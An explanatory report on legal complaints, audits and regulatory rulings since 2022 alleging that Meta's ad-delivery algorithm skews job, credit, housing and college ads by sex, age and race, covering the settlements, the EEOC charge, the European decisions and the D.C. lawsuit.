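# Complaints of discriminatory delivery of Meta's job, credit and education ads since 2022

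## How Meta decides who sees an ad, and what the 2022 housing settlement covered

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes its money by choosing which ads to show to which people. Since 2016, journalists, civil rights groups and US federal agencies have accused it of allowing or causing some people to miss ads for homes, jobs and loans because of their race, sex or age. The early accusations concerned advertisers who deliberately excluded people, while the later ones concern ads whose advertisers excluded nobody.

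One such ad sought truck drivers around Durham and Raleigh, North Carolina. It was open to adults of every gender, but men made up 94% of the people who saw it, according to *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, 2022), a legal charge on behalf of an association of women drivers.

### Targeting, delivery and the auction

An ad on Meta's platforms goes through two stages. In the first, targeting, the advertiser uploads text and an image, picks a goal such as clicks on a link, sets a budget and describes the people it wants to reach, for instance by place or interests. Everyone who fits that description is in the *eligible audience*. In the second stage, *ad delivery*, Meta's system selects which members of the eligible audience see the ad. The budget seldom covers all of them, so delivery usually leaves some people out. *Skew* is a difference in make-up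 between the people who saw the ad and the eligible audience, and it does not by itself establish whether anyone broke the law.

Meta makes this selection one showing at a time. When a person scrolls towards an empty ad slot, the system gathers the ads whose eligible audience includes that person and holds an automatic auction among them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the scoring rule:

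total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Meta shows the ad with the highest total value, which combines three numbers. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, though most advertisers set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them. The estimated action rate is a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely the person seeing the ad is to take that action. The quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether its wording looks sensational. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's models control all three numbers and that the advertiser sees none of them.

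In an invented example of this rule, a trucking firm bids 10 on a job ad with a quality score of 0.02, and the best rival ad is worth 0.15. For a user with a predicted 2% chance of clicking, the trucking ad scores 10 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.22 and wins. For a user with a predicted 1% chance, it scores 10 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12 and loses. Both users were in the eligible audience, but a difference of one percentage point in predicted interest determined which of them saw the job. The break-even point is a predicted rate of 1.3%. In real auctions the rival ads vary from slot to slot, so the cutoff varies too, but a higher predicted rate always favors the trucking ad.

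### Where the skew comes from

Although the example doesn't mention sex, delivery skews by sex, age or race when the predictions correlate with these traits. The models learn from past behaviour, such as clicks on ads and engagement with pages. If men have clicked on truck-driving ads more often than women have, the average man will get a higher predicted rate than the average woman, and more men than women will be above the break-even point. A woman who badly wants the job may still get a low prediction because her past behaviour resembles that of women who ignored such ads.

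Removing sex from the data does not reliably prevent skewed delivery. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes an effort to remove features from its models for housing, job and credit ads if they use traits people report in their profiles, or if their names suggest such traits. But the pages people like, the groups they join and their friends' activity can reveal much of the same information. Another Meta tool, Special Ad Audiences, looked for users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and Meta had told the public that it ignored gender and age. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022), when the tool was tested with an all-male customer list, it still produced an audience more than 95% male, compared with 99% for the older version that used sex. That tool was used for targeting, but a delivery model working from similar data faces the same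 problem.

The Justice Department also alleged a feedback loop. Before 2019, housing advertisers had excluded some people, who therefore could not click on the ads. A model trained on data from those years would probably underestimate these people's interest and continue to withhold the ads. The department did not say how large this effect was. The mechanism is plausible, and it could operate without ill will from anyone after 2019.

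Competition can skew delivery even when the predictions are equal. If every user in the earlier invented auction had a 2% predicted rate, the trucking ad would score 0.22 for everybody. But if other advertisers, such as a shampoo brand, competed harder for women, so that the best rival ad scored 0.25 for a woman and 0.15 for a man, the trucking ad would reach the men but not the women.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found that an ad's budget affected the share of men and women who saw it on Facebook. They ran the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach.

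Meta accepts in its 2023 paper that competition, and differences in people's interests or activity, can affect who sees an ad even when the targeting and the model's inputs look neutral. The disagreement is over how to interpret the resulting differences in who sees an ad. Meta suggests that if younger people click more on certain job ads, showing them more of those ads may look reasonable. But it also concedes that women may express less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models there, and that a system that follows their clicks then perpetuates the existing disparity.

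### The 2019 settlement and an experiment from the same spring

The first round of litigation against Meta, then called Facebook, did not address how the company decides who sees an ad. From 2016, ProPublica had shown that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by race, and it had found job ads from well-known companies that excluded people by age and gender. Civil rights groups, a union and individual job seekers brought five lawsuits and charges. Facebook settled them together in March 2019, agreeing to pay about $5 million and make a set of changes.

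The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement with the company and the other parties, lists the terms. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit, which Meta now labels special ad categories, could no longer target by age, gender or zip code, or target an area with a radius under 15 miles. They also had to use a separate portal with fewer targeting options. Facebook agreed to change Lookalike Audience, its machine-learning tool for finding users who resemble an advertiser's customers, so that for these ads it no longer considered gender, age, religious views, zip codes or group membership. The changed version was called Special Ad Audiences. The terms did not require Facebook to change how it delivered ads, though it did promise to engage researchers and advocates to study the potential for unintended bias in social media platforms'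 algorithms.

The following month Ali and colleagues published an experiment on how Facebook delivers job ads. They advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different stock photographs, to the same audience of North Carolina voters, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those who saw ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw ads for taxi companies were 75% Black. Every ad faced the same competitors for the same people, so the differences had to come from the ads' content and how Facebook's system responded to it.

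Two further tests showed that the system relied on more than people's reactions to the ad being shown. In the first, Ali and colleagues took photographs stereotypically of interest to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but the image data stayed in the file. All adult US users were eligible to see the ads. Those with hidden "masculine" images reached an audience of about 60% men, compared with about 45% men for those with hidden "feminine" images. In the second test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, though men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. The most likely explanation is that software classified each image and used earlier data to predict who would be interested in it.

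These results describe Facebook's system as it was in 2019, with ads optimized for clicks, and the researchers said they could not generalize to all job ads. But the experiment showed that ads with identical targeting can reach very different audiences. This made it difficult for Facebook to maintain its claim that the federal housing department had no evidence that Facebook's delivery system played a role in discrimination.

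### The government's case

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had opened its own complaint in August 2018 and formally charged Facebook in March 2019, days after the civil rights settlement. Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, and negotiations followed. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company in New York under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, and filed a settlement the same day. The suit was the Justice Department's first to challenge algorithmic bias under that act.

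By then the government had run its own tests. It aimed more than 150 real ads for houses in two adjacent towns, one more than 60% African-American and the other more than 90% white, at people who lived nearby. The eligible audience held equal numbers of Black and white users, matched on income, sex and age. The Justice Department alleged that, over some 80,000 showings, Facebook steered ads for the mostly white town towards white users and ads for the mostly Black town towards Black users. The department called the steering substantial and highly statistically significant but gave no percentages. It said further tests had ruled out users' expressed interest in either town as the cause. Without the match on income, Meta could have answered that the system was sorting people by what they could afford.

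The suit relied on two legal concepts that recur in the later complaints. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as sex, age or race. The government alleged that Meta had intentionally classified users by such traits and designed algorithms that relied on them. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. On this claim, the government argued that no business necessity justified how Meta used its algorithms for housing ads, and that Meta could have earned its revenue and shown people relevant ads by less discriminatory means.

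In the trucking example, if the model's 1% estimate depended partly on the user being a woman, a complainant may have a treatment claim. If it depended only on her past clicks, an impact claim fits better, and Meta can reply that predicting interest is a legitimate purpose. Proxies, meaning data that stand in for a protected trait, don't fit neatly into either claim. Ebadolahi (2025), who is also one of the lawyers for the women truck drivers, argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that steering ads by a protected trait or a proxy for it may violate both prohibitions. The New York court never had to choose between these arguments because the parties had already settled.

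### What the settlement bound Meta to do

Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the audience that sees a housing ad more closely match the eligible audience. Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act and about a millionth of its 2021 advertising revenue. It denied all wrongdoing, and the agreement contains no finding of liability.

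The two sides agreed on targets for the new system, without which the agreement would have lapsed at the end of 2022. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that court oversight would run through 27 June 2026, four years after the judge approved the deal. That date has now passed.

The settlement's obligations covered only housing ads, defined to include ads for residential mortgages, homeowner's insurance and home appraisals as well as sales and rentals. The court's order therefore applied to mortgage ads but not to ads for credit cards or warehouse jobs. The VRS had to correct for only two traits, sex and estimated race or ethnicity, although the government had also alleged discrimination by religion, disability and family status. Age was not included because the Fair Housing Act does not protect it. The government gave up only its claims under that act, so other federal agencies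 could still pursue Meta over job ads.

On the day of the settlement, Meta's vice president of civil rights wrote in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (Austin, 2022) that the company also planned to use the new method for job and credit ads. He listed age among the traits the method would address. Meta began using it for US housing ads in January 2023. By 26 October 2023 it was also running on US job and credit ads, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

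This extension to job and credit ads was voluntary. The settlement set no targets for those ads, and under its closing terms, promises left out of the text were not binding. Meta had to pay an outside reviewer to check its compliance, whose role was to verify the housing targets. Neither the settlement nor the extension covered ads for colleges.

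## Job ads: the women truck drivers' charge and the European cases

Meta began using its new delivery method for job ads in 2023. On 1 December 2022, while the company was still testing the method, the association Real Women in Trucking filed a charge against Meta with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal laws against job discrimination. A charge is a formal complaint that people normally have to file before they can sue under those laws. The association filed on behalf of its members and all other Facebook users who had missed job ads because of their sex or age since January 2020.

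### The ads in the charge

Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, the association's lawyers, collected more than 75 real job ads that ran between 2020 and 2022 and were open to adults of every age and gender. The audience figures came from Meta's Ad Library, a public archive that gives the age and gender of the people who saw certain ads. Ads for manual jobs, like the North Carolina trucking ad, went mostly to men, while ads for office and care work went mostly to women.

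| Job advertised | Less-reached sex, share of viewers | Viewers aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers, North Carolina | 5% women | 11% |
| Fleet mechanic, Chicago | under 1% women | 9% |
| Heating and cooling technicians | 3% women | 2% |
| Administrative assistant, school | 2% men | 6% |
| Homecare aides | 6% men | 1% |
| Nurses in correctional institutions | 22% men | 18% |

The lawyers compared these figures with the makeup of the Facebook users whom Meta lists as interested in job hunting, about 54% of whom are women and about 28% of whom are 55 or older. Using all adult US users instead makes little difference, since 52% are women and 23% are 55 or older. Older people were underrepresented whether an ad went mainly to men or to women, so gender stereotypes about jobs can't explain the age gap. Even an ad about the paint company Sherwin-Williams's commitment to diversity went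 mostly to men, and about half the people who saw it were under 25.

The charge also concerns targeting. The lawyers found three job ads from September 2022 whose advertisers had excluded older people, which Facebook had promised in 2019 to prevent. Portland's transportation bureau advertised for engineers only to people aged 25 to 54, and Facebook showed that ad at least 30,000 times before removing it for breaking its policies. The other two ads came from community groups. Both included the word "hiring", but Facebook had not labelled either as an employment ad. Romer-Friedman said in Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* that if Meta has trouble recognizing job ads, it may also have trouble applying its new delivery system to them.

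### How much the ads prove

The lawyers could not draw a random sample because the Ad Library showed audience figures for a job ad only if Meta had also classed it, sometimes by mistake, as an ad about politics or social issues. The advertisers included fire departments, a town government and an environmental group, and their ads may not resemble ordinary job ads. The lawyers also chose which examples to present. The examples are good evidence that Facebook sometimes delivered job ads very unevenly, but they can't show how often this happened. Meta holds the same figures for all its job ads, and the lawyers pointed out that the EEOC could ask for them.

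The lawyers also had to infer part of each employer's targeting. An employer could not exclude women, but it could narrow the audience to people with certain interests, and a trucking firm might have picked an interest that more men than women share. To address this, Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi cited Meta's own figures for the interests that job advertisers could still use. Women were 51% of the users interested in construction and 49% of those interested in landscaping, but only 3% of the people who saw one landscaping ad.

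Women made up only 41% of the users interested in trucks, but that is still far more than their 5% share of the people who saw the North Carolina ad. If the eligible audience had the same proportion of men and women as Facebook's job hunters, a man in it was more than 20 times as likely as a woman to see the ad. If the employer had limited the audience to people interested in trucks, a man was still about 13 times as likely to see it.

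These figures do not rule out every form of targeting. After the 2019 settlement, job advertisers could use a lookalike tool called Special Ad Audiences. A trucking firm that uploaded a list of its mostly male drivers could have ended up with a mostly male eligible audience. The skew would then have arisen before delivery began, though Meta's software would still have produced it. The 2019 experiment by Ali and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers set the targeting themselves, so the experiment and the charge make a stronger case together than either does alone.

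The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. The lawyers compare the ads' audience with everyone looking for work, which probably overstates how many women want to drive trucks. Women are a small minority of truck drivers, so an audience that is 5% female would look much less surprising compared with current drivers. But that baseline would perpetuate past exclusion, which the law is meant to stop. The lawyers also argue that even a woman who works as a mechanic and is looking for a mechanic's job has little chance of seeing an ad for one. The Ad Library figures can't confirm this because they don't show which women missed the ads.

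All the ads ran before Meta extended its Variance Reduction System to job ads, so they are weak evidence of how Meta delivers job ads now. They are evidence about Meta's past conduct, for which the association seeks compensation.

### Whether Meta is an "employment agency"

The charge relies on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on sex, race, color, religion or national origin, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects workers aged 40 and over. Both federal laws apply mainly to employers, unions and employment agencies. Meta was not going to hire the truck drivers, so the lawyers have to show that it acted as an employment agency, which Title VII defines as anyone "regularly undertaking with or without compensation to procure employees for an employer".

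Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi say Meta does what a recruiter does. It identifies people who are looking for work, decides which of them might suit a given job, sends them the employer's message and directs them to where they can apply. Sometimes it also hosts the application form.

In earlier litigation over job ads, Facebook replied that it was like a newspaper printing classified ads, and that a newspaper is not an employment agency. The lawyers respond with the history of those ads, which many American newspapers sorted into "Male" and "Female" columns into the early 1970s. In *Morrow v. Mississippi Publishers* (1972), a federal court held that a newspaper could count as an employment agency if it took an active part in this sorting, and the EEOC later adopted the same view in its guidance. The lawyers argue that Meta does more than the newspapers did, because women could still read the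 men's column but never learn of a job ad that Facebook doesn't show them.

This is a good reply to the newspaper comparison, but the legal authority for it is weak. *Morrow* is a half-century-old trial court decision that other courts are free to reject, and agency guidance does not bind them either. Meta could also argue that it never labelled any job as male, and that the imbalance resulted from its predictions of who would click. Whether that counts as sorting by sex depends on what data its models used.

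If Meta is covered, the lawyers make three kinds of claim against it:

- **Advertising.** Both laws forbid job ads that indicate a preference based on a protected trait. The lawyers argue that choosing who receives an ad can indicate such a preference even when the wording is neutral.
- **Disparate treatment.** They allege that Meta used people's sex and age to decide who saw job ads, and so refused to refer some people to employers because of those traits.
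- **Disparate impact.** To the extent that Meta relied on other data that disadvantaged women or older people, they say it had no business necessity for doing so, because it could have used less discriminatory data.

The advertising claim has some precedent. In 1977 a federal court in Michigan ruled against a real estate company that had advertised homes in newspapers read mainly by one racial group. In 2019 the EEOC found that several employers had broken the law by excluding women or older people from their Facebook job ads. But in both cases the advertiser had chosen the audience. The association wants the EEOC to apply the same rule to a platform whose software selected the audience. When the association filed its charge, no US court had settled whether the rule applies to such a platform.

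To support the treatment claim, the lawyers cite a Facebook help page that listed "your age, your gender" among the information Facebook could use to choose ads. The page was about ads in general, so it does not prove that the models for job ads used either. In its 2023 paper on fairness, Meta describes removing such features from those models. If Meta did this early in the period the charge covers, the treatment claim is weaker and the impact claim matters more.

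### What became of the charge

On the day of the filing, Meta said that it was reviewing the complaint, that fairness in ads was "an industry-wide challenge" and that it was testing its new system. By June 2023 it was declining to comment on the charge, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

In December 2023 the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the American organization for older people, announced that its attorneys had joined the case, which the EEOC was still investigating. Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022) explains that a charge can end in several ways. The agency may sue the company, or it may issue a right-to-sue letter, which allows the complainant to go to court. Under Title VII a complainant can request that letter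 after 180 days, so the association could have asked for one from mid-2023.

No finding, closure, right-to-sue letter or lawsuit arising from the charge is public. *Upturn and Gupta Wessler file EEOC charge against Meta*, the lawyers' page on the case (Ebadolahi and Romer-Friedman), still gave no outcome in March 2026. The charge may have been closed, since the EEOC keeps its case files confidential and can close a charge without announcing it.

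In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement, and the EEOC adopted a policy of closing its investigations of disparate-impact charges. A former Amazon delivery driver whose charge the agency had stopped investigating sued to overturn the policy. HR Dive (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case on 25 November 2025 because the driver lacked standing (the legal right to sue). The ruling therefore did not decide whether the policy is lawful.

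The policy threatens only the disparate impact claim in the truck drivers' charge. It gives the EEOC no reason to drop the treatment and advertising claims. Title VII also still bans disparate impact, and private parties can enforce that ban in court. But the impact claim was the association's fallback. If Meta showed that its models for job ads never used sex or age, the EEOC might stop there, even if the models relied on other data that kept the ads from women. The association would then lose an investigator with the power to demand Meta's records. In a private suit, it could demand them itself only after persuading a judge that its complaint was strong enough to proceed.

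### Global Witness's tests in Europe

In Europe, complainants made more progress with a simpler experiment. Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, paid to run ads for real vacancies in the United Kingdom in 2021 and let Facebook choose who saw them. Men were 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% for pilots, while women were 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. Facebook also approved ads that the group had set to exclude women or people over 55, which the group withdrew before anyone saw them.

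Global Witness asked two British regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, to investigate. Facebook said it was reviewing the findings and that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. The regulators still had the complaints in mid-2023, and no decision from either is publicly known.

The group then repeated the test in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India, South Africa and again in the United Kingdom. It advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. The group limited the audience only to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, according to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). It asked Facebook to find the people most likely to click through to the vacancy. In the results submitted to the Dutch authorities,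 women made up 97% of the audience for receptionist jobs and men 96% of the audience for mechanic jobs, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice from the complainants' law firm. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports lower averages across the countries, with men making up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

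These tests avoid the main weakness of the American charge, because Global Witness knew whom it had targeted. But the group tested only a few occupations and told Facebook to aim for clicks, so an employer with another goal might reach a different audience. The tests also don't separate the effect of Meta's predictions from that of other advertisers competing for the same people. Competition alone, though, should push all job ads towards the same sex, and these ads skewed towards men or women depending on the job.

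### The Dutch and French decisions

In June 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on complaints under Dutch equal treatment law. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta Ireland, the subsidiary that runs Facebook's ads in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job ads to Dutch users. In Dutch and EU law, indirect discrimination is a seemingly neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification, similar to disparate impact in the United States.

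The Institute treated showing job ads on Facebook as a service, and Dutch law forbids service providers to discriminate, so the complainants did not have to prove that Meta was an employment agency. They also did not have to explain how the algorithm worked. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, Prakken d'Oliveira's notice about the ruling, the tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination. The burden of proof then shifted to Meta, which held nearly all the data, to rebut that presumption.

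Meta failed to rebut it. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's data points and, in the Institute's view, did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and act to neutralize any it finds, and that Meta had not shown it was doing so. This duty requires the company to look for skew before anyone complains, not just to compensate people for past harm.

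Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told the agency that Meta said at the hearing that its algorithm used age, interests, location and gender. The statement concerned the system in Europe and does not show what Meta's US models for job ads use, though an American court might see it as evidence of disparate treatment. The complainants also alleged age discrimination, which the Institute did not find.

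The ruling is not legally binding, but experts told Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, that a court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case went further. A Dutch digital rights lawyer said the ruling could lead the country's data protection regulator to impose fines or order changes to the algorithm. Meta declined to comment on the decision. It had earlier defended itself by saying that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, a restriction that applies in more than 40 European countries and territories. That does not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had aimed its ads at everyone.

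France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treats users differently because of their gender, and called this indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France deliver job ads without discrimination, and gave them three months to report what they had done. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. That deadline passed in early 2026, and no reply from Meta is public.

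As of late 2026, two national equality bodies have found against Meta, but no court is known to have ordered it to change how it delivers job ads in Europe. The complainants also asked the Dutch and French data protection authorities to investigate, and no decision from either is public. Meta has not announced that it will use its Variance Reduction System in Europe.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act could eventually impose binding duties, because its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". Providers of such systems will have to manage their risks, check the training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and keep technical records for regulators. Companies that fail to comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These duties were due to apply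 from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Whether the Act covers Meta's delivery system is less certain. The high-risk label depends on the provider's intended purpose for a system, and Meta could argue that it built its system to deliver ads of every kind. But Meta has a separate category for employment ads and applies special rules to them, so it can hardly claim it didn't foresee the system being used for job ads.

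## College and insurance ads: the race audit and the lawsuits under local law

When Meta voluntarily extended its new delivery system, it left out college ads, which federal housing and employment laws don't cover either. The main evidence about college ads comes from *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), which tested whether Meta shows ads for some colleges to a larger share of Black users than ads for others.

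### How the audit worked

The researchers compared for-profit colleges with public ones. In 2022 Black students made up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. For-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities, and their students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. A model trained on that history might predict that Black users are more likely to click on a for-profit college's ad. The researchers therefore looked for two colleges that would seem like similar opportunities to a user but had recruited different groups in the past.

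The researchers kept only four-year colleges that admitted about half or more of their applicants and offered part-time degrees online, so that users' school grades and distance from campus would matter little. Each college also had to have at least 5,000 students and already advertise on Meta. Three for-profit and nine public colleges met these conditions, and the researchers matched each for-profit college with a public one. For example, they matched Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are.

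A paired-ad audit runs closely matched ads under the same conditions, so that differences in who sees them can be traced to the platform. The two ads in each pair ran for the same 24 hours and had the same target audience, $50 budget and goal of sending people to a website. In the first experiment, they differed only in the college's name, its link and a picture of its campus or logo. Having more Black users online that day, or other advertisers bidding more for white users, would have affected both ads alike. If both ads had reached an audience that was 60% Black, the researchers would have counted no skew.

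Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports which media market they are in. North Carolina's public voter records list race. The researchers uploaded lists of 15,000 Black voters from one group of markets, such as Raleigh, and 15,000 white voters from another, such as Charlotte. They could then count viewers in the first group of markets as Black and viewers in the second as white, ignoring viewers anywhere else. To avoid measuring a difference between cities, they repeated each test with the markets swapped. This method misclassifies a Charlotte voter who is visiting Raleigh, but such errors would tend to make a gap between the two ads look smaller rather than create one.

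### The measured gaps

For each pair, the researchers calculated D, the Black share of the people who saw the for-profit ad minus the Black share of those who saw the public one. They then applied a one-sided Z-test, which compares D with the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

Z = D ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s is the Black share of the two audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people each ad reached. A Z above 1.64 counts as significant because a gap that large in the predicted direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. In one run, about 54% of the people who saw Strayer's ad were Black, compared with 47% for Colorado State's. Each ad reached roughly 1,900 people, so the typical chance gap was about 1.6 percentage points, and the actual gap was 4.6 times as large.

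| For-profit and public college | Gap with neutral ads, two runs | Gap with the colleges' own ads, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 points | 10 and 11 points |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 points | 12 and 13 points |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 points | 9 and 12 points |

Only the 2-point gap was not significant. A correction for running several tests at once did not change the results.

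The last column comes from a second experiment, which used ads the colleges had run. Most of the faces in the for-profit colleges' ads were Black and most in the public colleges' ads were white, so the researchers chose ads that fit this pattern. The gaps widened, but Meta's system was not solely responsible for the increase because the colleges had chosen the pictures.

A third experiment used DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three large for-profit colleges that had faced legal action over their marketing. In both runs, the Black share of the audience was 8 percentage points higher for DeVry's ad than for Colorado State's. The gap was 5 points for a second pair of colleges and an insignificant 1 to 2 points for the third. The paper's labels conflict on whether the for-profit college in the third pair was Keiser or Grand Canyon.

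The for-profit ad had the larger Black share in all 18 of these comparisons, and 15 of the gaps were significant. The researchers ran 12 more comparisons with voters from Florida and North Carolina. The for-profit ad had the larger Black share in all 12, and ten of those gaps were significant.

### What the audit can and can't show

This is strong evidence that Meta's system caused the gaps, because the advertiser's targeting and the competition were the same for both ads. The colleges were matched less exactly. Some users may have recognized one college's name or had relatives who studied there, though the researchers avoided elite colleges to try to limit this.

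The audit also can't separate Meta's initial predictions from users' reactions while the ads were running. If more Black users clicked on Strayer's ad in the first few hours, the system may have then shown it to more of them. Meta could argue that it was responding to real interest. The disparity would remain, but the argument would be relevant to whether Meta intended it or could justify it. The researchers couldn't see whether the model used race, a proxy for race or only past clicks.

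The audit did not track whether anyone applied to a college, so it doesn't measure harm to students. The gaps with neutral ads were also modest. In the Strayer run, 47% of the people who saw the public college's ad were still Black, so Meta was not keeping that ad from Black users. Even a small shift could affect many people over thousands of campaigns, but only Meta has the data to count them.

Education ads probably still fall outside the VRS, Meta's new delivery system. Meta widened its credit category in January 2025 to cover financial products and services, with the same targeting limits as housing and employment, according to its developer page *Ads and Commerce*. The wider category includes insurance, according to Loomer's advertiser guide *Special Ad Categories*, but Meta's help text still did not list education in September 2026, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas. The targeting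 limits don't show that Meta applies the VRS to insurance ads. Brody (2025) wrote in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying* in November 2025 that the system left out both education and insurance.

### The lawsuit over college ads

On 11 February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in the city's Superior Court. The center alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. The center calls this "separate and unequal" service, a phrase that echoes "separate but equal", the doctrine that once allowed racial segregation in the United States.

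The suit relies on two local laws. The D.C. Human Rights Act forbids businesses that serve the public from denying anyone full and equal enjoyment of their services because of race. It covers free services and businesses with no premises in the city, so the center doesn't need to show that Meta is a college or an employment agency. It also forbids practices that have a discriminatory "effect or consequence", which allows a disparate impact claim.

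The city's Consumer Protection Procedures Act lets public interest organizations sue on behalf of consumers, and it treats a breach of the Human Rights Act in a consumer transaction as an unfair trade practice. The center argues that users give Meta their data in exchange for a service that includes personalized ads. In a second claim, it accuses Meta of deceiving users by promising them the most relevant ads while choosing those ads partly by race.

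The statistics on college ads come from the 2024 audit. The center reports no test on residents of the District, though it says that about half of the city's Black high school graduates go on to further study within a year. As evidence that Meta can learn users' race, the center cites a Meta tracking tool on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam. The center says the tool recorded students' clicks about their ethnicity. If so, Meta received such data, but this doesn't show that it used the data to deliver college ads. The center wants the court to stop the practice and award damages.

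### How the judge answered Meta

Meta asked the D.C. Superior Court to dismiss the suit. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected each of Meta's arguments and denied the motion on 24 July 2025 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

Meta first argued that the center had no right to sue because it had not identified the consumers it represented. The judge held that Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District were a specific enough group. Meta also objected that the center had not said how many of them, if any, had received these ads. The judge said the court would address that when it considers the merits.

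Meta then argued that the center was using the wrong part of the Human Rights Act. A separate provision on discriminatory advertising bans only ads that indicate a business will refuse people service. No college ad in the case did that, so the claim would have failed under it. The judge called the claim of unequal service "archetypal" and found the advertising provision irrelevant because the center objected to how Meta distributed the ads, not to their wording.

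Meta argued that the center had shown neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact. The judge answered that the center had identified a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and linked it to a racial disparity. She did not discuss whether Meta had a good business reason for that practice. Brody, who used to lead the legal team behind the case, reads the order as upholding both the disparate treatment and disparate impact claims. The order does let both proceed, but nearly all its reasoning on this point concerns impact.

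On the consumer claim, Meta said the center had identified no misleading statement. The judge pointed to three alleged misrepresentations, all about how Meta describes its ad system, and noted that the law does not require anyone to have been misled.

Meta's last defense was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. Meta argued that the center was trying to hold it responsible for the colleges' ads. Judge Williams followed a colleague's earlier ruling, which neither side disputed, that Section 230 covers only harms arising from particular third-party content. The alleged harm here came from the steering, not the ads' content. In her view, Section 230 did not apply merely because there would be nothing to steer if colleges didn't advertise.

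The order does not find that Meta discriminated. At this stage, a judge must assume the alleged facts are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The case can continue even if the plaintiff seems unlikely to win. The center still has to prove that Meta skews real college ads shown to people in the District, and Meta can try to justify any skew the center finds.

Brody expects Meta to say that it shows people what is relevant to them. He answers with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which the Supreme Court held that a railroad could not justify refusing a Black passenger a dining-car seat by citing low average demand among Black passengers. The comparison works well if Meta's model treats users as members of a racial group but less well if it relies on each person's own clicks, and only Meta's records can show which it does.

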